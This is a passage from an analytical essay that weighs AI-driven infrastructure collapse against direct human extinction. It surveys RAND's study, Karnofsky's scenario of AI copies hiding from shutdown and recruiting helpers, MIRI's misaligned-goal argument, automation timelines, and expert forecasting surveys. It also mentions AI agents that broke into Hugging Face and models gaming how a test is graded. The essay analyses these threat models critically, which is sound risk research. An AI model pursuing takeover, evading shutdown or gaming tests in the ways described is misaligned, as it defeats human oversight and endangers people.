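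For climate change, the team concluded that carbon dioxide could not make the whole planet uninhabitable, but that much stronger greenhouse gases could. A few hundred million tonnes would be enough, less than the world's yearly output of plastic. The team called this a true extinction threat that could falsify its hypothesis, but added that it is unclear what AI would contribute. Production on that scale would be hard to hide. In 2018 atmospheric scientists detected about 13,000 extra tonnes a year of emissions of a banned gas, CFC-11, and later traced much of it to eastern China. If one part in 10,000 of a 300-million-tonne stockpile leaked, monitoring stations would have a good chance of detecting the 30,000 tonnes released, provided they were looking for that gas.

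Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to carry out any of these plans:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it

These findings are less comforting than the claim in the article's subtitle that killing everyone "wouldn't be that easy". The team dismissed one threat, could not rule out another and found that the third was physically possible. The reassurance comes from the four requirements an AI would have to meet, but the study gives no estimate of how likely an AI is to meet them. The requirements are also not independent, since an AI that could persuade people to help might persuade them to connect it to a chemical plant.

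The direct route also includes people who use AI as a weapon. A group that wanted to kill everyone could already act in the physical world, but it would probably die in the epidemic it started, or run out of supplies, before it could find the last isolated survivors. Such an attack is more likely to end in catastrophe than in extinction.

### An AI that is already in control

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, replied to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. Its main objection is that RAND's scenarios put events in the wrong order, because the AI has to kill everyone while governments, armies and hospitals are still working against it. An AI that had already taken control would face no such opposition, so it could build whatever it lacked and kill people by any method, over any length of time.

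The Observatory adds that conquerors seldom need to kill many people. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the population. By this reasoning, RAND's threshold was thousands of times too high, because it required everyone to die when a frightening show of force might be enough.

The Rotterdam figure leaves out most of what made the conquest possible. A German army had already fought its way across the country and was threatening to bomb more cities. The occupation then depended on soldiers, police and Dutch officials who carried out orders. An AI without troops would need something to replace all of them. On the other hand, foreign armies liberated the Dutch, and after a worldwide takeover there would be no outside army to do the same.

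A commenter raised a different objection, that the reply changes the subject and offers no example of how an AI would kill everyone. The Observatory's author answered that past genocides needed only simple technology once the killers had control. But those killers had many human helpers. An AI that relied on helpers to kill everyone else would then have to kill the helpers and manage without them. An AI in control would therefore be free of the time limit in RAND's scenarios, but it would still need to be able to keep itself going.

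The Observatory is right that takeover would come before extinction. This makes takeover the hard step, and the AI may or may not choose extinction later. If it never does, the outcome is permanent human disempowerment. Evidence that AI could take over therefore supports a high existential risk more strongly than a high risk of extinction.

### Whether AI could win by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues on his blog Cold Takes that AIs with ordinary human ability could take over if there were enough copies of them. He supposes that, around 2036, a company builds the first AI able to do any job that a person can do from a computer. Training a model takes much more computing power than running it. Using published estimates of the computing power needed for each, Karnofsky calculates that the computers that trained this AI could then run several hundred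 million copies of it for about a year.

That would be more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, or roughly 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and could also find ways to run more copies on each one. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

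Karnofsky accepts that switching off the computers would make a takeover harder, but thinks the AIs could find somewhere safe from shutdown. They might recruit people to rent property and servers for them, or make a company's computers appear to be doing ordinary work. From there they could build up money, allies and military equipment, and wait. He expects some warning signs but points out that revolutions have them too, and that people can go from peace to open fighting very quickly when they see a chance to win.

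Karnofsky deliberately assumes that the AIs all want to overthrow humanity and will work together to do it, and much of his argument depends on this assumption. Several hundred million AIs that serve different owners are not a single force, and some of them would be guarding the computers that others wanted to seize. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, expects roughly this. In a podcast interview summarised in *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025), he argues that breakthroughs spread quickly through the industry, so nobody gains a lasting advantage, and that people's own AI assistants will block attacks by other AIs. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power between companies or countries offers no protection if the AIs on every side prefer to cooperate.

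Koçak and colleagues used language models to break down the arguments that guests on the same podcast made about AI. They found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. The two sides disagreed about how fast AI will advance and about cause and effect, such as whether people could recover from a failure of control, but rarely about what AI can do now. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, says there would be no second chance, while LeCun describes an endless contest of measures and countermeasures. More facts about current models will not settle the disagreement unless they bear on those predictions.

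### Why a superintelligence might not keep people alive

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, give the reason that Karnofsky leaves out. MIRI argues that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal, so companies that want AI to do long projects will build systems that behave as if they had goals. It also argues that training doesn't let developers choose those goals precisely. *The Problem*, an introduction to the institute's views, predicts that systems of human-level generality will lead quickly to superintelligence.

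In The Great Simplification's *TGS 203 Nate Soares Transcript* (2025), Soares explains why this would be fatal even to people in the remote Amazon. Most goals are easier to achieve in a world transformed to suit them, and humans can live only within a narrow range of conditions, so the AI need not hate anyone to kill them. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* compares the two possible endings to what happens to wolves. Ranchers shoot wolves that threaten their cattle, and developers build suburbs that leave wolves nowhere to live.

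The suburb comparison casts doubt on RAND's requirement that an AI aim at extinction. RAND's team assumed that nobody could heat the planet to a lethal temperature by accident, which is reasonable as long as people run the world's industry and would notice. An AI that ran industry for its own purposes could heat or pollute the planet far beyond what humans can bear without having any goal concerning them, though it would first have to control most of the world's industry.

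Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the hope that an AI would find people useful. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of chess, where a human paired with an AI plays better than a human alone but worse than the AI alone. It adds that doctors who use AI to diagnose patients often do worse than the AI by itself, and argues that the same would eventually apply to building a power plant. But chess and diagnosis are thinking tasks, and a program that can play chess without human help still depends on a great many people for its electricity.

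The weakest step in the case is from possible goals to likely ones. *The problem* (2025) argues that most goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for us. Even if that is true, developers don't pick a goal at random. They train systems on human writing and reward behaviour that people approve of, which makes some goals far more likely than others. The proportion of possible goals that are bad would be a good guide to the risk only if training had almost no influence on what a superintelligence pursued. Yudkowsky and Soares think its influence will be weak and hard to predict. Others think today's mostly obliging models are evidence of the opposite. Current models can't settle the question, because nobody has a superintelligence to test.

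The book includes a worked example, which The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* describes as a parable in which a superintelligence explores many ways to gain power and then releases an engineered disease. Yudkowsky and Soares don't predict that events would follow this path. An AI that started an epidemic would face the difficulty RAND identified, because the people who fell ill would include those who kept its power stations running.

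### How long AI will depend on people

Richards, an AI researcher at McGill University, and three others, including Agüera y Arcas, based their argument on this difficulty in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023). They say that AI does not compete with humans for resources, because humans supply it with energy, materials and chips.

A superintelligence would recognise that it depends on people and protect them, much as people have reason to protect the plants that make their oxygen. Richards and colleagues accept that an AI might decide to get rid of humans if mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories all ran without them. But they expect full automation to take a long time, and think each major step towards it would give people a chance to intervene.

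This puts them closer to Yudkowsky and Soares than it first appears. Both sides agree that an AI with no need of people could be dangerous, but they differ over how soon such an AI could exist and whether anyone would stop it. People can use the chances to intervene only if they notice them. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux warns that people might lose their ability to direct their own lives without any clear, dramatic moment. Each new task they hand to AI could feel like a convenience. Similarly, a company that automates a chip factory will profit from it and may find no reason to stop.

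Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, gives forecasters a specific milestone to debate. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. It would need robots to repair power lines, mine quartz, make chips and build more robots. An AI that killed everyone before reaching that point would also destroy itself. Cotra stresses that a takeover could come earlier, with AI in firm control while people still did essential physical work.

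In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree sharply about the timing. Lee is a journalist who has covered robots and self-driving cars for years.

| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| When AI could manage without people | More likely than not within 10 years | Less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years |
| What holds robots back | Mainly their ability to think and learn | Also their hands, batteries, durability and repair costs |
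| Knowledge that only workers have | AI could learn it in training or by trial and error | Recovering it could take decades |
| A route without humanoid robots | Tiny machines based on biology might come first | Possible, but it might take decades to develop |

Lee's best evidence is the slow spread of machines that already work. He saw self-driving delivery robots on a university campus six years ago and expected them to be everywhere soon, but they still aren't. He also imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishing and leaving the machines and textbooks behind. The rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra answers that chip factories are under great pressure to expand, so companies have good reason to train AI on those skills.

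Cotra's forecast is plausible if a few million capable robots would be enough, but Lee's doubts are stronger if the job needs hundreds of millions. Cotra mentions current production of about 10,000 humanoid robots a year. If output doubled every year, factories would have made about 10 million after ten years, 100 million after between 13 and 14 years, and a billion after about 17. Robots would also have to be kept in repair. If each lasted only a year, about 5 million of the 10 million would still be working after ten years.

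#### A small surviving base

An AI might not need to run the whole modern economy. Some people argue that after a collapse, one capable AI with a few chips, some solar panels and a pair of robots could rebuild from scrap. Solar panels can last 30 years and don't need a grid. Every abandoned house and data centre would contain spare parts, and each chip the robots recovered could run another copy. The AI could make new chips by slow, simple methods that no company would find profitable, because it would have no competitors and no deadline.

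Sceptics reply that modern machines need a constant supply of parts and the power would fail within days or weeks if the people who run the grid died. This objection is strong if the AI runs in ordinary data centres, but much weaker if it has prepared its own power supply.

The minimum size of the base depends on how much computing a dangerous AI needs. A top AI chip draws about a kilowatt, and a typical solar panel averages perhaps 80 watts over day and night, so one chip would need about a dozen panels and some batteries. The largest current models run on many chips, and a 100-megawatt data centre would need more than a million panels. Future models may be far more efficient, but nobody has shown that a few chips could support a system able to rebuild an industry.

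Surviving would also be much easier for an AI than defeating the remaining people. An AI with two robots and a shed full of solar panels could not hunt down millions of people, and any group that found it could break it. It would become a threat only if it rebuilt faster than they did. Rodriguez's estimates for human recovery run from a century to tens of thousands of years, so an AI might have time to do this. This is the only version of the small-base argument in which wrecking infrastructure could serve an AI's purposes, and it depends on robots that can repair one another for decades without outside help.

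### What this means for infrastructure

An AI's treatment of infrastructure would depend on how many people it still needed. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI population. An AI that relied on that many people would have to keep power, food, transport and payments working for most of the economy, because workers such as miners in Chile and technicians in Taiwan depend on them. If it needed only a few thousand people, it could protect a handful of sites and let everything else fail. Cotra thinks that at this stage a small number of coerced or willing helpers would become a serious concern. If it needed nobody, the systems that keep people alive would be useful to it only for their materials.

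A capable AI that planned to take over would therefore have good reason to keep infrastructure running at first. Rodriguez describes a scenario from the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo in which a superintelligence converts car factories to make robots. In the meantime, it could coach unskilled workers through construction jobs over their phones. Governments and companies would cooperate, because whoever built a robot economy first would gain enormous wealth and military power. Electricity would probably become more plentiful and reliable before such a takeover, so a long record without blackouts would not show whether extinction by the direct route was getting closer.

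Widespread sabotage makes more sense for attackers who can tolerate the results. A state at war doesn't depend on its enemy's grid, and a terrorist may not care about surviving. A less capable AI might cause a blackout because it didn't foresee the consequences. An agent as narrowly focused as those that broke into Hugging Face could damage a power system without considering that its own computers ran on it. So the AI systems most likely to cripple infrastructure may be ones that could never take over the world.

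There are exceptions. An AI could attack infrastructure selectively, for instance by cutting power to a rival's data centres while leaving its own supply alone. It could also threaten a blackout to make a government give in, as the German army threatened to bomb more Dutch cities. Either might be over in days, without requiring the months of worldwide failure that count as a collapse, though a threat that went wrong could do great harm.

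The people fighting a rogue AI might do more damage to infrastructure than the AI would. Vox explains that large models already run across several data centres and that a rogue one could copy itself to others, so stopping it might mean shutting down much of the internet. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined the feasibility and risks of a global internet shutdown and of a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. Cole and colleagues used such a pulse as their worst case for the loss of industry. If a government used one and millions starved, the loss of infrastructure would have killed them, although the danger began with an AI takeover.

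RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to work out what the attack meant and recommend a response. The exercise can show how officials might react under pressure, but it provides no evidence that AI agents could carry out such an attack, because the attack was part of the script.

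### What the systems of 2026 can do

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, by a large group of experts, concluded that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. Axios lists the abilities that would have to improve: planning on their own over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The break-in at Hugging Face came after that assessment and is evidence of progress on some of these abilities, though the agents' activity came to light within weeks.

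| Premise of the direct route | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI can break into computers | Strong, from real intrusions and from tests of models such as Claude Mythos |
| AI agents will join an attack that nobody ordered | One clear case, the break-in at Hugging Face |
| AI pursues aims its makers did not intend | Shown for narrow aims, such as learning how a test is graded, but not for a lasting aim of gaining power |
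| AI can hide from a worldwide effort to shut it down | Not shown |
| AI can keep itself running without people | Not true of any current system |
| Some weapon could reach every isolated community | Not shown for humans or AI |
| A superintelligence would have goals that leave no room for people | Theoretical argument only |

The evidence is strongest for the premises about software and weakest for those about the physical world or minds that don't exist yet. The same software skills also support the infrastructure route, so advances in AI hacking raise both risks. They raise the risk of direct extinction much less, because breaking into computers is only the first step on that route.

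Investigators can find an AI that hides badly, but one that hid well would look like an AI with nothing to hide. The lack of a known case is therefore only moderate evidence that current systems can't hide well. AI's physical dependence on people is easier to check, because nobody could conceal a fully automated economy of mines, power stations and chip factories.

Progress in AI research could shorten the gap between the two. In another issue of Planned Obsolescence, Cotra calls AI "adequate" in a field when machines could keep producing at least something in it without any people. No major industry has reached that point. On farms, for example, the tractors would stop if every worker did. Earlier in 2026, Cotra thought AI was probably just short of adequacy in AI research. She thought teams of agents left to themselves would get stuck within weeks, but expected AI to become adequate in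 the next couple of years. She thinks the systems produced by automated research could then learn physical work from far less data than today's models need.

That last step is a forecast, and Lee's experience with delivery robots is a reason to doubt it will happen so quickly. It would also change the comparison between the two routes more than any other step. Cotra wants researchers to map the whole chain from mines to data centres, count the people it can't run without and track the number over time. A fall from tens of millions to a few thousand would remove much of the protection that AI's dependence on people now gives, even if no model had ever tried to harm anyone.

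## Reading the forecasts

Nobody can measure the chance that AI will starve a tenth of humanity or kill everyone, so people who want a number usually take one from a survey. Quoting the headline figure is quick and makes surveys look easy to compare, but a careless reader can mistake a forecast of a costly cyberattack for a forecast of mass death. It is safer to check which question the forecasters answered and use the figure only for that question, though this takes longer and often gives an upper limit rather than an estimate. The check matters for the claim about infrastructure because none of the main surveys asked forecasters to separate deaths caused by a collapse of critical systems from deaths caused more directly.

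### What experts expected in mid-2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which consists of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results of the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June.

The institute asked about harm on two scales. The smaller was an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters thought there was a 25% chance it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance it would come by 2035.

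Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, and transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked lower. This is good evidence that AI will first do serious damage through infrastructure. But the ranking concerns an event that could kill as few as 50 people. A catastrophe starts at about 800 million deaths, 16 million times as many, and its most likely cause may be different.

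For the larger scale, the institute asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. It asked for a forecast under different futures. In the slow-progress future, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid-progress one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030.

| AI catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
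|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These figures cover every way AI could kill that many people, so they set an upper limit on the probability of the infrastructure route. A forecaster who gives AI catastrophe a 1% chance by 2030 can't consistently give more than 1% to catastrophe through failed infrastructure. The limit also holds for medians, because if no forecaster's figure for the part exceeds their figure for the whole, the median for the part can't exceed the median for the whole. However, the institute describes the catastrophe as "directly caused by AI", so some forecasters may have left out a famine that followed an AI-driven blackout, and their figures wouldn't limit the probability of that outcome.

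Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether the death toll would ever reach 10%, since some expected earlier, smaller disasters to lead to protective rules. If those panellists are right, an AI-driven blackout that killed a few hundred people could make a larger catastrophe less likely.

The institute also asked about catastrophes from any cause. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk this century to AI assuming rapid progress, and roughly 30% assuming slow progress. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every path to catastrophe that one without it is hard to imagine. Others saw large risks that don't involve AI. The two groups might classify the same nuclear war differently if it began with an AI system misreading a radar signal.

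Forecasts of cybercrime are even further from the question of collapse. Victims reported losses of nearly $21 billion to the FBI in 2025. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, with a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more in the rapid case. Many respondents expected deception to drive the increase, through faked voices, faked videos and messages tailored to each victim. This kind of fraud can ruin people, but it doesn't disable infrastructure such as water pumps.

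### How likely rapid progress is

To get a single figure from the table, a reader has to decide how much weight to give each column. For an earlier LEAP report, the institute asked panellists what percentage of the LEAP panel would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. The report presented the average answer, 23%, as the average expert's probability of rapid progress by 2030, an error that titotal points out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The figure therefore can't simply be used as a weight.

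A person can give quite different answers to the two questions. Suppose someone thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. They expect the panel to call it rapid 90% of the time if it really is rapid, and 20% of the time if it isn't. Their chance that the panel will say "rapid" is then

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 36%

Even this is a probability about the panel's verdict, whereas the survey question was about a share of panellists. At least one respondent, a superforecaster, admitted misreading the question. The institute corrected the wording of its report and replied that the error didn't affect the main findings. That is fair, because this was one of 18 questions, but the error does matter to anyone who wants to combine the two columns.

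With the moderate scenario left out for simplicity, a 23% weight on rapid progress would give a 3.8% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, a 50% weight 6%, and an 80% weight 8.4%. Raising the weight from 23% to 80% therefore roughly doubles the estimate.

Events in 2026 support a higher weight than people would have chosen a year earlier. In April and May, the panel forecast the longest software task that any AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

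### When $100 billion counts as a catastrophe

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Queensland and the MIT FutureTech research group, gives much higher figures. It reports a Delphi survey of 272 experts, who answered anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and could then revise their own. Over three rounds between September and November 2025, they assessed 24 kinds of AI risk. For each risk in their own field, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

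The panel estimated that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if organisations and governments carry on as they are. It put the chance at 21.5% for "dangerous capabilities", such as an AI's ability to deceive people or design weapons, and at 21.0% for "weapons and cyberattacks". With pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, it put both at about 12%.

"Catastrophic" covers far more here than in LEAP. The experts' scale covered ten areas of harm, and an outcome could reach the top level in any of them. More than a million deaths would reach that level, as would $100 billion in financial losses, a global loss of privacy or the worldwide collapse of democracy. Halstead and Righetti's rough upper limit for damage from a computer worm is $150 billion, so a worm could reach the top level without killing anyone.

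Infrastructure is one of the study's ten areas of harm. The top level of its scale is continental or global collapse, with the example "multiple countries without power". The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal fits that example, although it ended within a day. An expert who focused on the word "continental" would probably have wanted something larger, but the scale set no minimum duration, so an outage far too short to be a civilisational collapse could qualify.

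The study doesn't include a separate risk of crippled infrastructure. Cyberattacks share a category with biological, nuclear and autonomous weapons, so nobody can tell how much of the 21.0% refers to attacks on power or water. The ratings of vulnerable sectors don't measure this risk either. The panel rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable. Agriculture, which shared a category with mining, construction and manufacturing, was rated lower. Saeri and colleagues link this to its lighter use of AI, although a farm that uses no AI still needs diesel, fertiliser and a working market.

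Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) dropped the qualifications. It reported a one-in-five chance that, within five years, AI would become dangerously good at making weapons or do harm that "could kill millions", although the experts had given no separate probability for millions of deaths. The University of Queensland's press release, *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), was more careful, listing a million deaths, $100 billion in losses and the collapse of democracy as alternatives.

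Another tempting mistake is to combine the categories. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

Saeri and colleagues warn against reading their results this way. They didn't ask for the combined probability, and the risks are probably correlated. The categories also overlap, so two of them could include the same attack.

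The Delphi study's figures are also higher because they are means, which a few very high answers can pull up, whereas LEAP reports medians. If five people answer 1%, 1%, 2%, 20% and 80%, the median is 2% and the mean is about 21%. Saeri and colleagues add that their panel consisted of specialists in AI risk who had no record of accurate forecasting and may have been especially worried about their own fields. The study shows what such specialists worry about, but its 21% is almost no guide to the chance that a tenth of humanity dies.

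### A question about infrastructure that has an answer

Forecasts about the next few months are less dramatic, but people can check them. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) asked about attacks on critical infrastructure in G20 countries before 1 July 2026. The final combined forecast from 67 people was 4%. No such attack happened, so the question resolved "No".

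The threshold for disruption was low, since a two-hour outage or a loss of more than $1 million could be enough. The other conditions were stricter. The attackers had to use AI substantially, and a government, security firm or similar body had to link them to a state. Spying without disruption didn't count, nor did a shutdown the operator ordered purely as a precaution, as at Colonial Pipeline.

The question therefore excluded many attacks that matter to the infrastructure route. Attacks by criminals or unidentified hackers didn't count. Nor could a blackout in Kyiv or Caracas, because Ukraine and Venezuela aren't in the G20. The attacks on American water systems began four weeks after the deadline, and nobody has shown that they involved AI. A "No" here means that no attack met every condition in time, but AI-assisted hacking could still have risen sharply.

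If a forecast event does not happen, that outcome reveals little about how good the forecast was. Someone who said 4% gave the actual outcome a 96% chance, and someone who said 20% gave it an 80% chance, so the result favours the lower forecast by a factor of only 1.2. It would take many similar questions to show which person was better at judging the risk.

An earlier question had the same result. *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus whether such a disaster would be widely attributed to an AI cyberattack before 2025. Users put the chance at 1%, and it didn't happen. Both results fit the record of small losses so far, but neither is evidence about an attack thousands of times larger.

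### The ratio of catastrophe to extinction

The best-known figures that separate catastrophe from extinction are older and come from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In it, 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts, argued in teams and tried to persuade one another. The medians below are from Hadshar's write-up of the AI results with the institute. Catastrophe had the same threshold as in LEAP. Extinction meant that AI left fewer than 5,000 people alive, which is slightly looser than requiring everyone to die.

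| By | Experts: catastrophe | Experts: extinction | Ratio | Superforecasters: catastrophe | Superforecasters: extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.35% | 0.02% | 18 to 1 | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 100 to 1 |
| 2050 | 5% | 1.1% | 4.5 to 1 | 0.73% | 0.03% | 24 to 1 |
| 2100 | 12% | 3% | 4 to 1 | 2.13% | 0.38% | 5.6 to 1 |

Both groups thought an AI catastrophe several times as likely as extinction, and the gap was wider in the nearer term. A supporter of the infrastructure claim could cite these ratios, which are in the last row. For three reasons, however, they don't show that crippled infrastructure is four to six times as likely as direct extinction.

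Every extinction is also a catastrophe, so the experts' 12% for catastrophe includes their 3% for extinction. Without extinction, the catastrophe figures fall to about 9% for the experts and 1.75% for the superforecasters, and their ratios to the extinction figures fall to 3 to 1 and 4.6 to 1.

Even that subtraction is unreliable, because the difference between two medians need not be the median difference. An invented panel of three has the same medians as the experts:

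| Forecaster | Catastrophe | Extinction | Catastrophe without extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| B | 12% | 11% | 1% |
| C | 30% | 1% | 29% |
| Median | 12% | 3% | 2% |

Subtracting the median extinction forecast from the median catastrophe forecast gives 9%, but the median forecaster in this panel puts catastrophe without extinction at only 2%. To get the right figure, an analyst has to subtract each person's answers first and then take the median of the differences.

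The largest problem is that the deaths could have causes other than infrastructure failure. Tournament participants who thought AI could cause such disasters named engineered diseases, nuclear weapons, tiny robots, attacks on supply chains and technologies that don't exist yet. Only the attacks on supply chains clearly resemble the infrastructure route. A pandemic that killed a billion people would count as a catastrophe without extinction even if infrastructure kept working.

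The comparison therefore depends on the share of catastrophes that infrastructure failures would cause. If we use the rough subtraction and treat all extinction as direct, infrastructure failures would have to cause more than a third of the remaining catastrophes in the experts' forecasts to be likelier than extinction. For the superforecasters, the threshold is a little over a fifth. The tournament didn't provide that share, and its figures run to 2100, whereas the likelihood version of the claim concerns the next decade.

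The ratios for other dangers are much higher. The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was 54 times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons (4% against 0.074%). For pathogens, adding the separate forecasts for natural and engineered ones gives a ratio of 150 to 1. The superforecasters evidently expected most nuclear and biological catastrophes to leave many survivors, but thought an AI catastrophe was much more likely to cause extinction.

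This suggests that the forecasters weren't thinking of a power failure when they estimated the chance of extinction. Suppose infrastructure collapse accounted for all of the experts' 12%, and one collapse in a hundred killed everyone within a generation, which is the top of the range given earlier. The chance of extinction would then be 0.12%, far below the 3% they gave. Most of their extinction risk must come from something deadlier than a collapse, although the figures don't show whether that is a pathogen, a takeover or something else.

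The tournament figures also omit permanent disempowerment, which counts as neither catastrophe nor extinction if people stay alive. A low forecast may therefore reflect the narrow question rather than a general lack of concern.

### Whether the forecasters have been right

The tournament's participants predicted AI's abilities poorly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reviews the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions settled so far. Across four tests of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

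People who expected faster progress did better, but they still made errors relevant to this question. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looks at predictions from 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for a mathematics test and a machine-learning test were almost exactly right. On a set of professional hacking challenges, they expected a top score of 62%, but the best model reached 82%. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear danger from its models to "high", which it did. Hacking skill adds to the risk of crippled infrastructure and biological skill adds to the risk of direct extinction, so these errors don't clearly show which danger is greater.

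The tournament's risk estimates may be too low as well, and a follow-up survey offers some support for this. Participants were asked to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour entirely, exists by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. For people who now think AGI is nearly certain by 2070, these conditional figures are more relevant than the original ones.

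But forecasters can underestimate what AI can do without underestimating the harm it will cause. They rated AI attacks on infrastructure unlikely in both the RAND and the Metaculus questions, and both questions resolved that way. The same tournament participants also overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't simply slow to believe in new technology.

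The record also doesn't show whose views on extinction to trust. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on the settled questions, and neither group beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. Forecasters' accuracy was unrelated to how much they worried about long-term risk. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. That is a reason to prefer a panel's median to any one famous person's opinion, but it doesn't prove that the median is right about an event with no precedent.

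### How far people in the same group disagree

A median can also hide disagreement within a group. Among the tournament's superforecasters, the highest estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for roughly half of the variation in LEAP forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest.

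Discussion has done little to close the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds during the tournament, despite prize money for persuading others. The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the sceptical group's 0.12%.

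Part of the difference between groups may come from who took part. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Roughly half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Experts recruited in another way might have given quite different medians.

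The form of a question can matter even more. When the institute asked members of the public to give the chance of extinction as odds, such as "1 in 1,000", their estimates were about a million times lower than when it asked for percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be smaller for experts, who mostly had settled views, and for superforecasters, who are used to small probabilities. That is plausible, but even a tenfold effect could change a 3% estimate to 0.3%.

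The 4 to 1 ratio is just as fragile. Because nobody can yet check forecasts for 2100, the tournament rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. Among the five AI experts who did this best, the median forecasts were 3% for catastrophe and 0.24% for extinction, a ratio of 12.5 to 1. Among the best 16 superforecasters, the ratio was about 21 to 1. Skill at predicting other participants' answers may have little to do with skill at predicting the future, so these ratios aren't necessarily better than the originals. But they show how much the comparison can change with the choice of a few forecasters. They also don't measure what share of the deaths would come from failed infrastructure.

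## Setting priorities from the comparison

A government or donor can rank the two routes by how much harm each threatens, or rank possible projects by how much harm each dollar would prevent. Ranking the routes takes only a few numbers, but the larger danger may already be well funded, or nobody may know how to reduce it. Ranking projects is closer to the actual decision, but it requires estimates of what each project would achieve, which are even less reliable than the estimates of the risks. It makes sense to work out first which route is worse under one's own values and then ask what money could change, rather than give everything to the larger risk after the first step.

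### How much likelier collapse has to be

Suppose that only extinction counts, and let *q* be the chance that a collapse ends in extinction. The infrastructure route is then the greater danger if

P(collapse) × q > P(direct extinction)

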